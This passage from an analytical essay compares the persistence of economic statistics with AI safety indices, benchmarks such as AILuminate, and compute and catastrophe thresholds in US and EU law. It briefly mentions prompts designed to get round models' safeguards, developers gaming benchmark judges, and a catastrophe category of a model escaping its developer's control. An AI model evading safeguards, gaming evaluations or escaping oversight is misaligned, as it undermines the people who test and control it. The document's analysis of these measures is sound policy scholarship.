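The third norm, *certitude*, is a preference for rules that leave no room for judgement. Early IMF manuals let national statisticians decide which investments were meant to last. A later rule counts any stake of at least 10% of a company's voting shares as direct investment. Two people applying this rule will get the same answer, but it also counts large stakes that hedge funds plan to sell quickly. Certitude also favours single figures over ranges. The United States put its 2017 trade deficit with Mexico at $70.952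 billion, but Mügge and Linsi think "between $65 and $75 billion" might have been more honest.

*Coherence* means that all the figures should fit together in one system. If total investment is 100 and direct investment is 60, other investment must be 40, and correcting one figure forces a change in another. The system has also become more elaborate. The first IMF manual, in 1948, had fewer than 50 pages, while the 2009 edition has almost 400, plus a separate 600-page guide.

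The mismatched trade figures are good evidence that the data are poor, but they only weakly support the claim that these norms are responsible. Two countries can follow the same standard and still collect their data differently, in which case stricter comparability might help. The 10% rule is better evidence, because there the IMF gave up a more flexible method for one that was easier to apply uniformly.

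All four norms appear in the histories of unemployment, GDP and inflation. Discouraged workers were removed from the unemployment count partly because of doubts about certitude. Coherence is one reason for leaving housework out of GDP, since including it would also change who counts as employed. Comparability counts against Ireland's modified national income, and Mügge and Linsi quote Eurostat officials who reject GDP "a la carte". Continuity was part of the case for keeping the Carli formula in 2013. But professional norms also counted against the formula, because the RPI, which used it, lost its National Statistic status for failing to meet international standards.

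### Five mechanisms

These explanations overlap. It helps to separate them by what would have to change before the measure could.

1. **Coordination:** Several countries or agencies have to move together.
2. **Legal and contractual dependence:** A law or contract names the measure, so someone has to amend it or wait for it to expire.
3. **Professional norms:** Statisticians have to accept a break in a series, a less certain figure or a departure from what other countries do.
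4. **Theory built on the measure:** Economists have models that take the definition for granted, and need an alternative that is just as useful.
5. **Interests:** Some people gain from the flaw, and have to lose their influence or receive something in return. As Mügge points out, the choice of formula affects who gets what.

The table below is a judgement about how much each mechanism mattered in seven cases. A dash means there is little sign of it.

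| Measure | Coordination | Law and contracts | Norms | Theory | Interests | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule in the US headline unemployment rate | Some | Some | Main | Some | – | Nothing, but broader rates appear beside it |
| GDP without housework | Main | Some | Main | Some | – | Nothing, but separate accounts exist |
| Standard GDP and GNI for Ireland in EU rules | Main | Main | Some | – | – | Nothing, but Ireland publishes its own measure too |
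| House prices and mortgage interest in the US price index | – | Some | Some | – | Unclear | The bureau changed its method in 1983 and 1985 |
| Wage earners' index for US pensions | – | Main | – | – | Some | Nothing |
| Britain's 1914 basket | – | Some | – | – | Main | The cost of food subsidies in 1947 |
| Carli formula in the RPI | – | Main | Some | – | Some | Parliamentary pressure, then the last of the oldest bonds maturing in 2030 |

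Coordination matters most for GDP because countries share a standard for it. The price indices are national, so their flaws lasted for other reasons, mainly laws, contracts and the people who benefited from the flaws.

Legal dependence appears in every row, but its effect varies a lot. The US bureau could correct the housing error by itself, whereas the correction to the RPI needed a minister's consent and has taken far longer. (This difference may also matter for AI thresholds written into law.)

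Theory and interests can also speed up change. Cost-of-living theory gave the US bureau's critics a definite alternative to a fixed basket, and the bureau eventually adopted much of it. In national accounting, Coyle notes that every refinement in how finance is measured has made the industry look larger, which helped it argue for deregulation.

In none of the seven cases was a better method enough by itself to replace an old one. British officials had new spending weights from a pre-war survey, but adopted them only when the old basket had become too expensive for the government. Timing alone can't prove that money was the cause, and seven cases are too few for a general rule. They were also chosen as well-known examples of persistence, which leaves out the many definitions that statisticians corrected without a dispute.

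### When resistance to change is useful

Some of this resistance to change protects the figures. If a definition is easy to change, the people it makes look bad may change it. Britain's claimant count lost much of the public's trust for this reason. *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) describes a similar problem in nineteenth-century asylums, where officials judged the institutions by their cure rates, which became disputed and corrupted.

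Mügge and Linsi blame fixed rules for poor data, but accept that the rules often exist to prevent manipulation. Coyle regards international standards, along with independence, as statisticians' strongest defence against political pressure. "No statistician ever got into trouble by sticking to the UN-approved methodology," she writes. That was probably too optimistic, given that Greece prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, but the international rules did give Eurostat grounds for defending his figures.

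This is a strong argument against letting governments revise the measures used to judge them, but a weaker one against revision in general. An agency can fix a flaw and still make manipulation harder by announcing the change years ahead, publishing both versions for a time and letting outsiders check the reasons. It also matters whom the rules restrain. Britain's claimant count had too little protection from ministers, while the law on the RPI restrained the statisticians who could have corrected that index.

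## Grades for AI companies and models, 2023 to 2026

The people who design AI risk indices are now deciding what counts as evidence, who judges it and how to combine the judgements into one grade. A relief agency's statisticians made the same kind of choices about unemployment in the late 1930s. The oldest of the main AI indices dates from October 2023, and the designers can still change most of the rules without asking a legislature.

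### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest set of company grades. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The index is meant to measure how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy advanced AI. The institute hopes that policymakers and the public will use the grades, and that the companies will feel "reputational pressure" to improve.

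The Summer 2026 edition turned evidence into grades in five steps:

1. **Choosing companies.** Staff consulted Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, and looked at who was still investing in the most advanced systems. They also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This produced a list of nine.
2. **Collecting evidence.** They gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.
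3. **Sorting it.** They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.
4. **Grading.** Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain.
5. **Averaging.** Letters became numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains equally.

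| Domain | Indicators | One of the indicators | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before release | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | The model's score on HELM Safety | B− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether risk thresholds are measurable | B− | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Published research on preventing extreme risks | D+ | F |
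| Governance and accountability | 4 | The quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions | B+ | D− |

Averaging the domain grades equally gives existential safety the same weight as information sharing, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weights indicators evenly within each domain, each existential safety indicator counts for 1/24 of the overall grade and each information sharing indicator for 1/60.

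Reviewers could weight the indicators unevenly, and some evidently did. One new indicator covers military use of AI. Most of the nine companies now seek defence work, but reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, which still received the highest grade in that domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company mediocre or that two reviewers gave it a B and a D.

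Some indicators also depend on the institute's own views. A company gets credit towards its information sharing grade for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with careful safety practices could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with that policy.

The published letters fit a rule of rounding down. A B− is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B− and turned xAI's F into a D−. The institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ therefore depends on the rounding. (OpenAI's 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+, appears as a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text.)

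### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024, with seven experts grading six companies. The second edition, in July 2025, had 33 indicators, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In the third, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The fourth edition kept all 35 indicators and added military use and the handling of major safety incidents, both under current harms. It also added Mistral to the companies graded.

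| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

The Future of Life Institute says that it keeps indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. Within two years, it had adopted the norm of continuity that Mügge and Linsi found among statisticians. But a stable list of indicators doesn't guarantee a stable standard. The six indicators for risk assessment were the same in both editions, yet six of the eight companies graded both times got a lower grade in that domain in the second. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from a B to a C+.

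These companies may have become worse at assessing risk. Reviewers may also have expected more because the models had become more capable, so testing that deserved a B for a 2025 model might deserve less for its successor. Or the change may come from the panel, since two reviewers left and one joined. The grades alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. If the new panel had also graded the old evidence, readers could at least see how much of the change came from the reviewers.

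Other changes have clearer causes. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, and its information sharing grade fell from a C to a D. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios put that finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so at least some of the press covers more than the grades.

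The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also listed ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full whistleblowing policy in Anthropic's case. Such advice deliberately encourages reactivity, which does some good if the policy protects employees, but a company can also publish a policy and then ignore it. In 2026 reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

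### SaferAI's ratings of written commitments

Many developers have published a *safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will identify and control catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, produces a narrower rating of how well these commitments compare with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The rating's intended users include regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, campaigners and the developers themselves.

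Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all the scores. The criteria have fixed, published weights within four dimensions, which count equally. For Anthropic, the calculation is:

(26% for identifying risks + 21% for analysing them + 41% for treating them + 49% for governance) ÷ 4 = 34%

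That was the highest score. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Companies were weakest at defining how much risk is acceptable. None scored above 25% on this, because they used words such as "severe" in their frameworks without specifying how to measure severity.

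SaferAI gives a company less credit for writing "we may consider" than "we will", and does not check what the company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The researchers accept that they may overrate companies that break promises and underrate careful companies that write little down. Companies also get credit for having a process, even a poor one, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

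The first version of these ratings, in 2024, used all of a company's public documents. SaferAI then based them only on the framework, partly because large companies publish more, so the two versions measure different things. It now plans to keep the method fixed. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, which makes bias easier to detect than in the institute's confidential grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

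### What happened when the Transparency Index changed its indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on society. It is meant to help policymakers, journalists, customers and investors, and to get companies to disclose more. A company gets up to 100 points, one for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

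Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

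Each time the average score changed, the method had changed too. The rise in 2024 followed a decision to ask companies for reports instead of relying on what they had already published. But much of that rise was real progress, because the reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the indicators because AI development had changed, for example by relying more on data generated by other models. Some of the new indicators are hard to meet. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. The mix of companies also changed, and xAI and Midjourney, both new to the 2025 edition, scored only 14.

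Wan and colleagues write that earlier progress has "deteriorated". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports the same fall but says the new criteria should be kept in mind, which seems the better reading of the averages. Apart from the averages, there is also evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also fell for most of the companies graded in both years, by between 2 points for Amazon and 37 for Mistral. Scoring the 2025 evidence on both the old and new lists of indicators would show how much of the fall came from the new indicators. The US statistics bureau made a similar comparison when it ran two versions of its unemployment survey.

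In 2024 some companies responded to the index by setting up internal procedures for preparing their reports. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the same industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If they are right, reputational pressure may move companies out of the lowest ranks but no further.

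A transparency score is only a weak indicator of danger, because a developer could get full marks for disclosing in detail that its model is unsafe.

### How AILuminate grades models

AILuminate grades AI models and leaves the companies' practices aside. MLCommons, an association of technology companies and researchers, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore. The construct is how well a general-purpose chatbot resists requests for dangerous, illegal or undesirable content. There are 12 hazard categories:

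- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 secret prompts in each language, and another 12,000 are public so that developers can practise. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one reply. Several AI models then judge whether each reply breaks the rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons trained some of these judges on examples that three people had labelled by majority vote. It keeps the exact models secret because a developer could otherwise use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. This secrecy protects the test from reactivity but makes it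 harder for outsiders to check the judges.

The grade depends on two calculations:

violation rate = violating replies ÷ all replies

relative rate = the model's violation rate ÷ the reference model's violation rate

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies violate the rules |
| Very Good | Relative rate of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Relative rate between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Relative rate from 1.5 to just under 3 |
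| Poor | Relative rate of 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Models of this size are fairly small, so a "Good" means about as safe as the safest small models that anyone can download.

Suppose a chatbot gives 240 violating replies out of 12,000, a rate of 2%. If the reference rate is also 2%, the chatbot is graded Good. If better small models appear and the reference rate falls to 1%, its grade drops to Fair, although its answers are no worse. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise this way as the technology improves. But readers can't tell from the grade alone whether a model has changed, so they also need the violation rates to compare years.

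The judges rarely miss a violation, but they wrongly flag many acceptable replies. These errors partly cancel out because the judges make the same mistakes with the reference model, but the margin of error can still cover more than one grade.

Ghosh and colleagues name developers, businesses that build on the models, and policymakers as the main users. They offer a single grade to help people without technical knowledge answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns readers not to rely on the benchmark alone. The warning is justified because the basic test leaves out long conversations and expert attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several of the most advanced models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. MLCommons'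 separate benchmark for such attacks is still in draft.

Some of the companies whose models AILuminate can grade also helped design it. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the working group's participants, alongside universities and SaferAI. The 1944 Washington meeting on national income had a similar weakness, since the officials who compiled the figures also chose the definitions. They knew which rules were practical, but had less reason to choose rules that would make their own work harder.

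### Certificates, labels and a Chinese benchmark

AI grades are spreading to purchasing and compliance. In February 2026 MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced a programme to help businesses check whether AI systems are reliable, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. KPMG has also had one of its AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. An insurer could ask for such a certificate before covering a business that uses these agents. If premiums came to depend on certification, changing the standard would affect what policyholders paid, just as changing a price index affects pensions.

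The MIT Media Lab's ImpactBench instead measures whether a model's behaviour supports or harms the people who use it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and had another AI model score them. The results appear as an "AI Nutrition Label" for the public, with an overall letter grade and separate grades for matters such as flattery and support for learning. The models' ranking changed with the weights, so the overall grade depends partly on whose weights one accepts.

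China's government is building its own AI safety benchmark. On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and evaluate content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight. The centre wants a standard platform to help companies comply with regulation, so developers and regulators are the likely users.

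A ministry backs this benchmark. Developers can ignore a poor grade from a nonprofit, but they may not be able to ignore a test that their regulator uses. The benchmark's list of 31 risks could therefore become hard to change much sooner than the lists used by private indices.

### Choices that resemble those in economic statistics

| Index | Conduct or outcomes | Company or model | Disclosure or practice | Absolute or relative |
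|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Mostly conduct, with some outcomes | Company | Both, but mostly from public documents | Absolute, as each reviewer judges it |
| SaferAI | Promised conduct | Company | Written commitments | Absolute, against other high-risk industries |
| Transparency Index | Conduct | Company, mainly for its flagship model | Disclosure | Absolute, out of 100 |
| AILuminate | Results of tests | Model | Behaviour in tests | Relative, except for Excellent |

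The US unemployment survey counts people by what they do, because statisticians did not trust answers about what people wanted. AI indices have less choice about what to measure, because the catastrophes that most worry their makers have not happened and cannot be counted. The indices use conduct and test results instead. The AI Safety Index does include real incidents under current harms. For example, lawsuits over suicides counted against companies with good benchmark scores.

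The choice between grading companies and grading models resembles the choice between national product and domestic product, because each measure suits a different question. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know about the version of the model it would use, while an investor or regulator may care more about how the developer will handle the next one. A company grade can also be out of date within weeks if the developer releases a much more capable model between editions of the index.

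The most serious weakness of the company grades is probably that they rely on what companies disclose. Eurostat can inspect national accounts, but the Future of Life Institute has no such powers over companies. It says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Companies also rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the index has no indicator for that spending.

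### Indices built on other indices

The AI Safety Index takes the whole structure of one domain, safety frameworks, from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. That domain is a sixth of the overall grade. The institute left the scoring to its own reviewers, and the same four headings led to rather different results:

| Company | SaferAI's score | Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
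| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Part of the difference comes from timing, since Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. A score of 34% and a grade of B− also give very different impressions. SaferAI compares a framework with what an aviation or nuclear regulator might expect, while the institute's reviewers use their own judgement of what deserves a B. Meta and Google DeepMind also swap ranks, although only one point separates them in SaferAI's ratings.

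Four of the nine indicators for current harms are outside benchmarks, and one of these, HELM Safety, is itself an average of five older ones. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators evenly, each of the five would contribute

1/5 × 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/270

of a company's overall grade, or about 0.4%. A flaw in one old test would therefore hardly affect the result, whereas a flaw in SaferAI's scheme could matter a good deal. But the same tests may turn up in several places. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. ImpactBench, too, takes its 809 measures from 26 benchmarks.

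Borrowing saves money and lets a small organisation use work by specialists, but it also makes agreement between two indices weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic ranks first in both SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index, partly because reviewers for the AI Safety Index looked at evidence gathered for SaferAI's ratings.

An index that relies on other organisations' work is also vulnerable to changes in that work. For research on extreme risks, the institute uses a tracker from AI Lab Watch, a project run by Zach Stein-Perlman. It was last updated in September 2025, so the institute had to add newer research itself. If SaferAI revised its four dimensions, the institute would have to choose between adopting the revision, which would break its own series, and keeping a scheme that SaferAI had abandoned. The UK Statistics Authority will face much the same choice over the RPI after 2030.

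## AI risk levels and thresholds in law, 2023 to 2026

Most grades for AI companies and models have no legal force. Lawmakers have instead relied on two simpler numbers: the amount of computation used to train a model, and the number of deaths or dollars of damage that count as a catastrophe. Both have spread quickly from one law to the next, and the main American computing threshold stayed in use after the executive order that introduced it was revoked.

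### Counting the computation

A *floating-point operation* is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. Anyone can estimate it from the number of parameters and the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model learned from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. So

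training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but well below the 10²⁶ that American states use.

A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, they need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula works best for a model's main training run. It can give too low an estimate where a developer also trains the model using millions of practice answers that the model generates.

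Compute is used as a proxy for danger because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. By 2023 researchers had good evidence for the first claim, having found that performance improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute and data, but the second was more of an assumption.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. Two people who count the compute will get similar answers. And only a few rich companies could afford 10²⁶ operations, so a high threshold spared universities and small firms. Most of these advantages make compute reliable and convenient, but they are little evidence that it is a valid measure of risk.

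### Who can move the line

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object |
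| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models and reports of safety incidents, and a published safety framework from large developers | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties from January 2027 | Ordinarily the legislature |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties from January 2027, and independent audits from 2028 | Ordinarily the legislature |

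When President Biden signed the 2023 order, no developer was known to have used 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently knew that danger depends on more than compute. It required the commerce secretary to update these conditions regularly. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order because state legislators had already begun using it in their own bills.

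The EU's threshold is easier to change and matters less by itself. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users. A code of practice sets out one way to meet the resulting duties. The statement on the code at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The Commission kept it at 10²⁵ in its July 2025 guidelines for developers, published shortly before the duties began.

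In California, a 2024 bill would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Under SB 53, which he signed a year later, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

New York and Illinois followed California. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and that the state's emergency management agency will administer the law. Such an agency can issue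 guidance but ordinarily can't change a number in a statute.

These laws reach well beyond the three states because they cover any developer whose models people there can use. The states have about 20% of the US population but roughly 40% of the country's AI market, by the lawmakers' estimate in Capitol News Illinois (2026). The article describes the result as a de facto national standard.

### How the proxy weakens

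Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

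*Distillation* is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the answers of a large one (the teacher), and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Training a hypothetical student with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take only 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the American threshold. The EU Act's preamble counts computation used to generate training data. California's law counts any later training of the model itself but does not mention computation used for a separate teacher.

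Developers can also use more computation after training. A finished model may do much better on a hard problem if it reasons for an hour instead of a minute, or if many copies work together. None of this computation counts towards the threshold, even though it can make two products built on the same model differ a lot in what they can do.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to keep the group small, but a new model might then be exempt from duties that applied to an older, less capable one.

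One possible fix is to count *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw total for better training methods and so tracks capability more closely. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's safety policy in late 2025 required full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of further training. Effective compute is harder to use in a law, because an outsider can count chips and days but would have to trust the developer's estimate of how much its methods had improved.

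Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 paper that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for fixed thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter. They argued that crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination, and that the safeguards a model needs should then depend on how it performs in tests. Defenders add that the largest developers can use efficient methods too, so the most capable model at any time will usually be one that took a great deal of compute.

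The defence is convincing for a filter that someone keeps up to date. It is weaker for California's law, which has no other way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold. The state laws follow the defenders' advice in one respect, since crossing the threshold mostly brings duties to assess and disclose. Covering a harmless model therefore means some unnecessary paperwork for the company, whereas missing a dangerous one could do much more harm.

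### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53's second threshold defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

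Earlier bills had used other figures. Davis Wright Tremaine calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a company document, uses nearly the same numbers, as does a draft bill that Anthropic gave federal lawmakers. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware described the draft bill in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, following a report by Politico.

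| Document | People | Damage | What the number is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's vetoed bill, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Safety duties before and after release |
| New York's bill as first passed, 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Safety plans, and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | What developers must assess and disclose |
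| OpenAI's framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | The company's own risk assessment |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | More than 50 killed or injured | $1 billion | When the government may block a release |

Small differences in wording change which events qualify as catastrophes. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital network kills 10 people, seriously injures 60 and does $200 million of damage. That would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition, which covers only deaths. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, that would meet neither definition. The laws also set a fixed dollar threshold for damage. With 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 20 years would buy what about $550 million buys now, so the definition would gradually cover smaller disasters.

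The figures are not obviously unreasonable. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths is worth about $650 million, the same order of magnitude as the damage figure. This doesn't explain why lawmakers chose 50 deaths over 20 or 100. The numbers are round and easy to remember, like the 3% and 60% limits in the Maastricht Treaty.

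Anthropic's draft uses the number for a more serious purpose than California does. In California, it determines what a company has to assess and write about, so a slightly wrong figure does little damage. Under the draft, Tom's Hardware reports, the government could block a model *only* if it posed a risk of this size. The government apparently could not block a model that threatened to kill 40 people, however probable the deaths. An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer and its models, and the developer could pay for this as long as payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. Congress also put an existing measure to a more serious use when it tied pensions to a price index designed for wage earners.

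### Copying or agreement

New York is the best evidence that some of these thresholds were copied. Its legislature first passed a bill that set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people, then amended the law to match California's figure of 50. Nothing suggests that 50 had proved to be a better measure in the meantime. New York wanted the same rule as California because that spares developers a second set of assessments.

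Keeping rules uniform is a good reason to copy another state's definition. If two definitions are about equally sound, choosing the one that a large state already uses has no downside and saves everyone work. The Illinois legislature also added audits to the rules it copied. The definition of catastrophe doesn't yet meet the conditions for lock-in, because critics haven't agreed on a better figure that would be adopted if switching were easier.

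The compute threshold comes closer to lock-in. Its flaw is well known, and even its defenders want to rely mainly on something else. The obvious alternative, testing what models can do, is only partly workable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests stop distinguishing between the best models, results lack margins of error, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. For now, the lack of a good replacement explains the threshold's survival better than the effort of switching does. The gainful-worker rule survived into the 1930s for the same reason.

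### Proposals for a standard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal that names no sponsors, would replace companies' own risk levels with a government scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models, and check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

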